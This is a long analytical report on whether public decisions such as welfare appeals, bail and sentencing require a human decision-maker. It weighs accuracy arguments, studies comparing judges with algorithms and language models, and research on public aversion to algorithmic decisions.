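# Does legitimate authority require a human decision-maker?

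## What it means to say that a human must decide

Public authorities make enormous numbers of decisions about individuals. They grant or refuse asylum, stop and restore welfare payments, set bail, sentence offenders and release prisoners on parole. Software already plays a part in many of these decisions and could make some of them alone. Many people hold that only a human may rightly make certain decisions, however accurate machines become, and European data-protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Critics, including Huq in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubt that any general principle supports such a right, and some call the preference for humans a bias that leads to wrong decisions.

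The question is difficult partly because the terms used to discuss it are ambiguous. "A human must decide" can mean at least four things, "AI" covers machines with little in common, and "authority" and "legitimacy" have technical senses that differ from their everyday ones.

### Authority and legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons for belief, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a benefits officer's ruling settles what the agency will pay, and the claimant must accept it or appeal even if she thinks it is wrong. This report uses "authority" only in the practical sense, to mean the power to make decisions that others have a duty to obey or accept, and treats any judgment without that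 power, however expert, as advice.

Most theorists agree that the duty to obey a directive comes from its source, not its merits. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour binds even a driver who would have chosen 60. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that a directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, while advice is only one more reason to weigh. An authority's mistakes therefore matter a great deal, because a claimant who is right about her own case must live with a wrong ruling until somebody overturns it, whereas a patient can ignore bad advice.

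A risk score that a judge reads and may disregard is advice. If detention follows automatically from the score, the court is exercising its authority through an AI decision-maker, meaning an AI system whose output settles a case with no human judgment between it and the person affected. Evidence about one arrangement may not apply to the other. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) separates studies that compare machines with humans from studies of humans who receive machine advice. The review concludes that such advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Because that finding concerns how judges treat recommendations, it doesn't show what would happen if the score decided the case automatically.

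Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise authority. It is different from being correct and, on many accounts, from being just. John Rawls, for example, thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Someone who wrongly loses before a properly constituted tribunal can object to the result, but may have no grounds to object to the tribunal's right to hear the case.

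Sociologists often use "legitimacy" to describe what people believe. For Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if the people living under it believed in its right to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately adopts this sense because a system can perform well and still meet resistance from a public that does not recognise its right to govern. That problem is worth studying, but this report calls the public's belief "perceived legitimacy" to distinguish it from an actual right to rule. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot show whether the belief is true.

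Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions regularly blur this distinction. They point out that the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct became public. They expect public opinion to be an even worse guide with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, numbers look objective, and companies keep how the systems work secret.

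Their second complaint bears more directly on the argument about humans and machines. Even writers who do mean a moral right, they say, tend to replace it with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how power is used, while legitimacy concerns who holds it, such as why Magistrate Smith, and not some passer-by, may set a defendant's bail. On this view, good results don't remove the moral complaint against someone who has no right to the power they use. For example, if a friend handles money badly, you might invest her savings far better than she does, but you would still have no right to take them over.

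The illustration doesn't fully support Stone and Mittelstadt's argument. The friend's savings are hers to manage, so anyone else who steps in takes something from her. But nobody thinks a claimant should rule on her own disability appeal, so an outsider has to do it. When the choice is between two outsiders, being better at the job looks much more like a qualification for it. Stone and Mittelstadt also take a side in an ongoing dispute. On Raz's service conception, an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves, so competence can help determine who should decide. Whichever view is right, their warning against moving from "accurate" to "entitled" without an argument still holds.

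### Four claims that people run together

*Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) lists three requirements under the heading of human oversight: judges keep the final decision, humans bear ultimate responsibility, and judges can intervene if necessary. A court could allow judges to intervene without leaving them the final decision. Official statements are often even vaguer. Erin (2026), in *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*, a report on a Russian technology site, describes a planned AI judicial platform in Abu Dhabi that the authorities say will work under human control. That could mean that a judge decides every case or looks only at complaints.

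It helps to give the possible claims separate names:

- The universal claim: a human must make every decision.
- The selective claim: a human must make certain decisions.
- The review claim: a human must be able to review a decision, whoever or whatever made it.
- The authorisation claim: a human must stand somewhere in the chain of authorisation.

The universal claim, that legitimate authority always requires a human decision-maker, is hard to defend. Drivers must stop at a red traffic light even though no official exercises judgment at the moment it changes, and few feel wronged by that.

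Most people who say that a human must decide probably mean the selective claim, so they need to say which decisions require a human. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) picks out major trade-offs between values. It argues that an AI system that settles such a trade-off without human participation makes a moral choice look neutral. Other people would choose by how much is at stake, or by whether the decision condemns someone. These tests can give different results. For example, a disability ruling can decide whether a person keeps her home, yet it may depend on a factual question about how far she can walk.

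The review claim allows a machine to decide first. Huq notes that a legal right to a human decision could be a right to opt out, so that no machine handles the case, or a right to appeal to a person after the machine has decided. It also matters whether the reviewer reconsiders the whole case or only checks that the procedure was followed properly.

The authorisation claim is the weakest of the four. Read loosely, it is trivial, because people design and train every system. It is substantive only if it means that somebody entitled to delegate the power did so and set its limits. Stone and Mittelstadt offer insurance as a model, where legislatures and regulators authorise and constrain insurers but do not set anyone's premium. They also give a case where the chain of authorisation looks doubtful. When courts adopted COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring the risk posed by defendants, some influence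 over who stayed in jail passed to Northpointe, the company that developed it.

The universal claim implies the selective one, but the review and authorisation claims imply neither. This matters because a good argument for a right of appeal is easily mistaken for proof that a human should have made the original decision.

### Three kinds of AI decision-maker

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI systems into five classes by what each lets officials and citizens do. Three broader kinds are enough for the question of who may decide.

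A fixed-rule system, such as the benefits-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, applies rules that programmers wrote in advance. When those platforms failed, it was typically because someone had coded a rule wrongly or changed a policy's meaning while translating it into software. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work may deny them to women on maternity leave.

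A statistical predictor uses a formula that software derives from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each recorded fact a weight and turns the total into a probability. Experts can read those weights, but other predictors, such as large neural networks, are too complex for even experts to inspect usefully. Both kinds produce a score or a category without a supporting argument.

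A language model learns from a vast amount of text and can then read a case file and write a decision with reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, and found that precedent strongly affected the model's rulings. Some newer systems can also look up records and take further steps on their own, and Rystrøm and colleagues treat these systems as a separate class.

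An objection that is fair against one kind of machine may not apply to another. "It judges me by what other people did" is a serious objection to a predictor, but it is hardly relevant to a fixed rule, which applies a stated test to the claimant's own facts. The objection that machines cannot notice a relevant fact nobody foresaw is true of fixed rules almost by definition. It is much weaker against language models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, asked whether somebody had broken a rule, responded to both its wording and its purpose, much as people do.

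The objection that a machine gives no reasons also fails against a language model, which can write reasons, but those reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. Nor is thorough reasoning always correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found almost no relation between how comprehensive human annotators rated the models' legal reasoning and whether the predicted outcome was correct (a correlation of 0.08). This is weak evidence, because the annotators barely agreed with one another about comprehensiveness, but it gives no support for judging a ruling by how complete it looks.

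Scholars confuse different kinds of AI system as often as the public does. Among 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

### The equal-accuracy comparison

Arguments for human decision-makers can be instrumental or non-instrumental. The instrumental ones are based on results: humans decide better, for example because they catch odd cases or understand context. In non-instrumental arguments, the claim is that a machine's decision lacks something even when the result is the same. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly treats the performance of simple rules and a moral preference for human judgment as separate questions.

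An instrumental argument depends on facts that can change over time and between kinds of case. It may be decisive in asylum law today but irrelevant in tax law, and it may soon be out of date in both. A non-instrumental argument, if it works, applies however accurate automated decisions are.

People seldom say which kind of objection they are making, and many mix them. The equal-accuracy comparison separates them. We suppose that a human and an AI system make the same errors at the same rate, then ask whether anything is still wrong with using the AI system. If the answer is no, the objection was about accuracy. The errors themselves must match, as well as their number, because two decision-makers could each get one case in ten wrong while one of them made all its mistakes in cases involving a single minority.

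The comparison assumes that each case has a correct answer. This is plausible when a statute sets a test for disability, but much less so when a judge chooses between four years in prison and five. In sentencing, equal accuracy can only mean something looser, such as equal agreement with what careful judges would settle on. An objection that still holds when accuracy is equal may also be weak. It might justify spending some money on human officials, but not accepting even one more wrong decision.

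### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an agency hears 10,000 appeals a year from people whose disability payments it has stopped. Human officers now decide the appeals and get 12% (1,200) wrong, where a decision is wrong if a full and careful inquiry would have reached the opposite result. The agency could instead use an AI system that gets 8% (800) wrong.

The switch would mean 400 fewer wrong decisions a year, but it could leave some people worse off. If the system errs only where officers would also have erred, it corrects 400 decisions and introduces no new errors. If the two sets of errors do not overlap at all, it corrects 1,200 decisions but gets 800 wrong that an officer would have got right. The total number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second, 800 people a year could truthfully say that a human would have decided their appeal correctly.

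To compare the two at equal accuracy, suppose instead that the officers improve until they also get 8% of appeals wrong, and that they make the same errors in the same 800 appeals. A claimant who loses when the AI system decides would then also have lost if an officer had decided. The question is whether she has any complaint about the AI system's decision that she would not have had about the officer's.

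The four claims have different consequences for this agency. The universal claim requires it to keep its officers on all 10,000 appeals. The selective claim requires it to find out first whether stopping a disabled person's income is on the list of decisions reserved for humans. The review claim lets the system decide every appeal, as long as claimants who lose can take their cases to a person. The authorisation claim lets the agency go ahead once the legislature, or a body it has given that power, has approved the system and set its limits, even if no official ever opens an individual file.

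## The argument that requiring humans costs accuracy

If the invented agency keeps its officers, it makes 400 more wrong decisions a year than it would with the AI system. Critics of a human requirement ask what claimants gain from keeping the officers, and why that gain justifies the extra errors.

### From a human decision to a better one

Huq gives the most systematic version of this argument. He tests four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision. The first is accuracy across all the cases a system decides, and the second is the affected person's interest in taking part and offering reasons. The third is that machines may decide in a defective way, for instance by failing to treat people as individuals. The fourth is that relying on them may harm society, for instance by giving the state even more power over its citizens. He concludes that none of these supports a general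 right. The wish to deal with a person may fade as people get used to machines, and scattered individuals who opt out of automated decisions will do little to correct an imbalance of power.

Huq notes that the US Supreme Court has described the function of legal process as minimising the risk of wrong decisions, but has avoided recognising a constitutional right to a correct one, even for prisoners facing execution. The Court requires only that a procedure keep the risk of error acceptably low across all the cases it handles. If accuracy is a property of the whole procedure, a person who cares about it should want whichever procedure gets fewer cases wrong. Huq thinks the evidence often favours machine-learning tools for tasks that both they and humans can do, so an appeal to accuracy tends to support using the tools.

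Huq takes seriously the worry that a machine's errors may fall mostly on one racial group, but doubts that going back to human officials would solve the problem. Researchers have shown that a bail tool cannot equalise all the common measures of error between groups at once, and human officials can spread their own, more numerous errors just as unfairly. He adds that a right to a human decision may hinder engineers who could otherwise find and correct a machine's faults. He cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

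Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses the term more broadly than statisticians, who call a forecaster calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. At a minimum, the tool must rest on sound data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would add. The right would apply only to tasks suited to machines, which he took to be those with plenty of past cases and a measurable outcome to predict. In 2020 he excluded decisions with an ethical element, and therefore most trials. Cox (*Hardwiring Hercules?*, 2026) points out that this exception looks much less secure now that language models can write superficially plausible judicial opinions.

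The law professor Cary Coglianese gave the argument a more general form in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against any right to the worse, human process. He wants agencies to test AI tools thoroughly before using them and to audit them repeatedly afterward. He also counts delay against human systems, since some claimants now wait years for a ruling. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision.

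"Better" can mean more than "more accurate", though. Someone who thinks a person's judgment has value in itself can agree with Coglianese's principle and add that value to the dimensions that matter. A human decision could then be better even though humans make more errors. So the accuracy argument doesn't refute a human requirement by itself. It shows that the requirement reduces accuracy, and it is possible to say by how much.

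### The price of a human decision

Let h be the share of cases that humans get wrong and m the share that the machine gets wrong. Let L be the average harm done by one wrong decision, and V the value, per case, of having a human decide, leaving aside any effect on accuracy. If the two cost the same to run, requiring a human is worth it only when

V > (h − m) × L

The number of cases doesn't affect the comparison. In the benefits example h is 0.12 and m is 0.08, so having a human decide must be worth more than 4% of the harm of a wrong decision. If a typical wrong decision costs a disabled claimant a year's payments, having an officer decide must be worth about two weeks' payments to the average claimant, including those whose appeals the officer gets right. For parole, if a typical error keeps someone in prison for an extra year, the question is whether a prisoner would serve two more weeks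 to have a person decide. Some prisoners might, but it isn't obvious that most would.

If human decisions cost more or take longer, the extra expense or delay per case also goes on the right-hand side. If some errors are much worse than others, each kind needs its own term. For example, if all 400 of the officers' extra errors were payments to people who did not qualify, taxpayers would bear the cost and no claimant would go without money because of those errors.

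When the human and the machine are equally accurate, the threshold is zero, so at equal cost any value in having a human decide is enough to justify it. The threshold rises as the machine improves, but it can never exceed the human error rate, which is 12% in this example. Somebody who thinks a human decision is worth 20% of the harm of a wrong one can therefore favor keeping the officers however accurate the machine becomes, at least until cost becomes an issue. If they put the value at 5% instead, they should expect to favor the machine once its error rate falls below 7%.

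Evidence can establish the difference between h and m, but nobody has measured V, and people who put different weights on it can't settle their disagreement by pointing to error rates. The formula also assumes that a small benefit to each of 10,000 people can outweigh large losses to 400, which some moral philosophers deny.

### Judges and predictors

For years the standard evidence came from bail. US judges have to predict what a defendant will do if released before trial, and statistical software is good at prediction. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors compared judges in New York City with an algorithm trained on past cases. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday 2025) quotes their results. The algorithm could have cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did, or cut jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers found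 a similar pattern in national data. Huq cites another study, of defendants arrested for domestic violence, which estimated that letting a machine choose whom to release could lower the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

These studies share a serious difficulty, which is that researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, the data do not show whether release would have been a mistake. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom, such as a threat or a supportive family, that was not recorded in the file.

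Kleinberg and his co-authors got round part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases in New York reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm pick which of them it would also have jailed, until the total share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. They then compared the crime that remained. This method works only if lenient and strict judges assess defendants about equally well. Huq also doubts the bail result, because the benefit depends on how other people in the criminal justice system respond to more precise predictions, and they may not use detention less often or more wisely.

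A benefits agency faces a similar difficulty but can solve it. Only claimants who lose have a reason to appeal, so an agency that counts successful appeals will miss nearly all its wrongful payments. It could instead pay for full inquiries into a random sample of grants and refusals. The agency can check after the fact whether someone was disabled last March, whereas nobody can check what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

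Disagreement between judges also provides an estimate of human error, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two officers with the same file would reach opposite results in 20% of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Huq cites research on US asylum decisions in which the relevant facts of the case explained only about a third of the outcomes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) mentions a study of Louisiana judges who gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. However, consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because a machine that always gives the same answer may always be wrong.

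The most famous example of human inconsistency is weaker than its reputation. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session, almost never at the end, and about 65% of the time again after the judges took a food break. Advocates of AI judges still use the result. It appears, for instance, in Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a debate speech, and is described in the speech's notes as contested. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner then showed with simulations that much of the pattern could appear even if hunger had no effect on the judges. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids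 starting a long case just before a break will end the session with short, unsuccessful ones. Hunger may still have some effect, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how many prisoners it kept in prison.

### Language models and judges

Bail tools only make predictions, but a machine that replaced a judge in an ordinary case would also have to apply the law. Recent experiments directly test whether machines can do this.

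In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, precedent swayed GPT-4o but sympathy for the defendant did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students behaved much like the model. The researchers tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule, and even by telling it to consider sympathy, but it still acknowledged the sympathetic facts and treated them as legally irrelevant.

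Posner described a later experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Federal judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, known as a choice-of-law problem. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. The judges also seemed to follow the law more often when it was a precise rule than when it was a looser standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

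Models have done less well on other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1, now an older model, scored up to 88.4% when it could look up documents. But the models' written decisions cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, and their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students judged 41.8% of answers from 15 models useful to a practising lawyer. That figure averages strong and weak models, so it is little guide to how well the best ones did. An AI grader rated only 8.8% of answers useful, so a measured success rate can depend heavily on the grader.

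These results make it plausible that the best current models apply a clear rule to settled facts more accurately than judges do. They don't show that a model that does well on US choice of law will do as well on cases in Bogotá or Warsaw, so an agency would have to test the system on its own law and cases.

### When people dispute the right answer

In the choice-of-law experiment, an "error" meant a departure from the law. The researchers concede that this can be misleading when the law is a standard such as "reasonableness", because a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard gives her. The war-crimes result is ambiguous in the same way, since whether the experienced judges or the model erred depends on whether sympathy should affect the appeal.

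Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, lean towards the second reading. They reason that experienced judges are generally better at the job than students, so a model that decides like a student probably lacks something. But experience might make judges laxer as well as wiser, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Posner's preference for humans doesn't seem to depend on accuracy. He said in the lecture that in a case so close that it could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..."

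Even in baseball, accuracy depends on what counts as the right call. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, according to Hasday, and even opponents of automated umpires concede that the machines are more accurate. But some pitches clip the edge of the rulebook strike zone, and human umpires usually call them balls, as players and fans expect. The machine is more accurate on those pitches only if the written rule, rather than settled practice, defines a strike.

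Accuracy can be much harder to measure in legal cases. In a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all voted to acquit a teenager, finding too little evidence of shared criminal intent. The judge in the real case had convicted quickly, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one shows how hard it is to define an error. All three models were wrong if the appeal court is the standard, but someone who thinks the evidence was too thin will say the judge and the appeal court were wrong.

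Hasday suggests scoring human and machine judges by how well their decisions match those of appellate judges. This would give an agency a usable number, but it also defines a correct answer by human judgment. A machine could therefore outperform trial judges but could never correct a mistake that all appellate judges share.

When the right answer to a question is disputed, choosing a machine to decide it also means choosing an answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a paper from Vanderbilt Law School, describes a study that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and she can fully compensate the other party. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Lawyers have argued about this question for decades, and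 a court system that bought one of these models to decide cases would settle it for every litigant by choosing which model to buy.

### One mistake made many times

Error rates also don't show how mistakes cluster. If the agency's officers average 1,200 errors a year and err independently, their total will almost always fall between 1,100 and 1,300. The AI system may average 800 errors and still be much less predictable. It might make 500 errors in most years but 3,500 in one year out of ten, when an update causes it to misread a common medical report.

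Whether that is worse depends on whether errors do more harm when many happen at once. If they don't, only the average matters and the system is still the better choice. But 3,500 wrongful decisions at once could overwhelm the appeal tribunal and the charities that help claimants, and they could all fall on people with the same illness. On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to notice and correct. Once the agency finds the misreading, it can correct the software and reopen every affected case, whereas it would have to find 1,200 unrelated human errors one by one. This supports Huq's point about fixing machines, provided somebody is looking for the fault.

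Independence also makes groups of humans more accurate than the single officer considered so far. Hasday draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. If three officers, each wrong 12% of the time, voted on every appeal, the majority would be wrong in only about 4% of cases, half the AI system's rate. This would take roughly three times as many officer-hours, and the real improvement would be smaller because officers share manuals and training. Still, humans are sometimes less accurate only because the government has paid for just one to decide each case.

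Running the same AI system three times would achieve much less, because the copies would mostly make the same mistakes. Using models from three companies might not help much either. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that people disagree far more than models do on the legal questions it covers, even when the models come from different families. But the contract study shows that models can also disagree sharply, so an agency would have to measure how much their errors overlap on its own cases before relying on one model to check another.

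### Being unsure what "better" means

Cox raises a more basic objection, that the arguments of Huq and Coglianese rely on the assumption that the people who build and buy a machine either know what a better decision is or can just pick a standard. But judges and officials are often unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts. Cox calls this normative uncertainty and distinguishes it from disagreement between people and from the problem of machines not doing what their designers intend. Even a single official, with a machine that did exactly what it was instructed to do, could be unsure what instructions to give.

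Simply following the most plausible standard can be irrational, because it ignores how much is at stake if that standard is wrong. Suppose the law gives payments to people who "cannot walk 50 metres", and a claimant can walk that far only in severe pain. The agency is 90% confident that it should follow the law's literal words and refuse her, and 10% confident that it should follow the law's purpose and pay her. Wrongly paying her would be a minor mistake that costs some public money, but wrongly refusing her would be a grave one, say 20 times as bad, because it would abandon someone the law exists to protect. If wrongly paying her counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for refusing and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for paying. The agency should therefore pay her, even though it thinks the literal reading is probably correct. A machine that follows only the literal reading will refuse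 her and every claimant in the same position.

Sometimes the answer is clear without any arithmetic. If the literal view permits either paying or refusing, and the purposive view forbids refusing, then paying is acceptable under both. A machine built with only the literal view might still refuse.

The arithmetic in the first case works only if mistakes can be measured on the same scale under both views, and Cox accepts that rival theories of law may have no common scale. The argument is even more limited as a defence of human decision-makers, because humans can make the same error. An official who always follows her favourite theory is no better than a machine that does, and designers could try to build a system that weighs several theories. Cox allows for this and suggests that machines could help judges think through their uncertainty. GPT-4o gave sympathy no weight, whatever its instructions,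 which looks like the behaviour Cox describes, but this is one result from one old model.

So Cox's objection counts against building a single contested standard into a machine and then calling its output accurate. It is much weaker where every plausible theory agrees that a decision was wrong, for instance because an officer overlooked a medical report or confused two claimants with the same name. An agency can count such mistakes without settling any question of legal philosophy, and a defender of human officers still has to explain what would justify more of these mistakes.

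## Whether the public's preference for humans is a bias

One possible justification for requiring a human decision-maker is that people want one. If that preference deserves weight, it adds to V, the value of having a human decide, and can justify some extra errors. Huq doubts that it deserves much weight. In a passage that Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review, Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" and expects today's children to find machine decisions unremarkable. The blogger Stephen Downes, responding in November 2026 to Inforrm's debate speech, asked why unease about machine judges isn't just another human bias that ignores the facts.

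### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it comes from. Suppose a woman is sure that a horse will win, but only because it has the same name as her daughter. The horse may still win, but her confidence is no evidence that it will. Critics of the preference for humans can argue in the same way:

1. People prefer human decision-makers for serious decisions about individuals.
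2. They keep this preference even when they learn that a machine is more accurate.
3. The preference therefore responds to something other than accuracy.
4. The best explanation is that people are used to human decision-makers and not to machines.
5. Familiarity is not a moral reason to choose a decision-maker, so governments should try to correct the preference and not defer to it.

If the preference for human judges isn't based on accuracy, it doesn't follow that it's based on familiarity. A patient may prefer to hear that she has cancer from her doctor rather than by text message, and learning that text messages contain fewer mistakes won't change her mind, because her preference isn't about mistakes. The preference for human judges may be similar, in which case it could be evidence of a value that people recognise but can't easily put into words. Even if the debunking argument succeeds,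 it shows only that public opinion is no evidence for the value of human decisions, which other arguments might still establish.

### Betting on the worse forecaster

The best-known evidence that people stick with humans after seeing a better machine comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most studies meant their own.

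The model did better in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast, and seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. The 741 people who watched both forecasters were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them saw it do better. Watching a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

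This preference looks like a real bias, because participants' bonus depended only on accuracy. In the first study, betting on the human would have earned $1.38 on average, and betting on the model $1.78. Participants who had not seen the model work had more confidence in it than in the human, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the bias. Seeing the model work put people off. Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

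*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, so some of the aversion may come from wanting control. That might explain why officials resist software they can't override. It is a weaker explanation for why a defendant would prefer a human judge, since defendants can't control a human judge or an algorithm.

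### Parole and surgery

Nobody in the forecasting studies had power over anyone else. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) studied decisions in driving, parole, medicine and war. In their parole study, 241 people from the US and Canada read about either a supercomputer or a human committee and rated how permissible it was for it to decide parole, on a five-point scale. The computer averaged 1.80 and the committee 3.42, a difference of 1.61 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

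However, the two descriptions differed in more than whether the decision-maker was human. The committee consisted of legal and mental-health experts and community representatives, while the computer did "calculations, estimates, and decision-making" for government agencies. Participants also read that parole depends partly on remorse and on victims' emotional testimony. Some participants may have been responding to the committee's expertise or to its community members. In a medical study with a more even comparison, either a doctor or a computer decided to operate on an injured child, who recovered. The computer still scored lower, but the difference was smaller, at 0.62 standard deviations.

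Bigman and Gray also found that most people gave up the preference when the difference in accuracy was large and easy to see. They asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should make a decision about surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer.

This result also gives a rough upper limit on V. If every unsuccessful decision counts as an error, the computer's error rate was 20 percentage points lower, so roughly 72% of participants valued a human decision at less than 20% of the harm of an error. But the choice concerned a fictional child, and people might choose differently if the advantage were only 4 points, as in the invented benefits agency.

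The aversion did persist in another version of the study, in which 409 people each rated only one decision-maker. The computer scored 2.49 and the doctor 2.94, and raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. But the higher success rate did not noticeably raise the doctor's score either, so it's hard to conclude that people ignored accuracy only in machines.

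### The fairness gap in court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the experiments most relevant to courts. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans read a story about a man who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Versions of the story differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was 0.58 in a second experiment in March 2021, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story.

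In the second experiment a hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30, which together are about as large as the gap. As a result, participants rated an AI judge who provided both about as fair as a human judge who provided neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is different from closing the gap between judges who follow the same procedure, as the average ratings show:

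| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Better procedure helped both the human and the machine judge. If anything, it helped the human slightly more, but the gap between them did not differ significantly across procedures. Using better procedure to offset the preference for humans therefore matters most where human officials now decide from documents alone and a machine could give everyone a hearing.

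The stories described both judges as highly accurate, but participants did not fully believe this. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the gap came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, and 27% from a belief that it was less thorough. Doubts about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to make his case for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions about how the beliefs relate to one another, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from factual beliefs about performance. The remaining 30% or so could reflect a value, a prejudice or something the researchers did not measure.

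English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, identify another factual belief that may contribute to the preference for humans. Across six experiments, 2,664 participants predicted how human and computer judges would rule on limited evidence, for example when a bus had killed a woman's dog and 85% of local buses belonged to one company. Participants generally expected the computer to be more likely to convict. In some versions, they also expected a human to give more weight to a witness than to such statistics, and a computer to weigh the two equally. Someone who rejects AI judges for these reasons is predicting how they will behave, and an agency could test that prediction on its own system.

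If people especially valued human judgment in decisions that condemn someone, the gap should be wider for sentencing for manslaughter than for a camera. The estimates rise from 0.35 for the camera to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the increase is not statistically significant. The first experiment may have been too small to detect it. The evidence therefore gives little support to the selective claim that humans must make certain decisions in particular.

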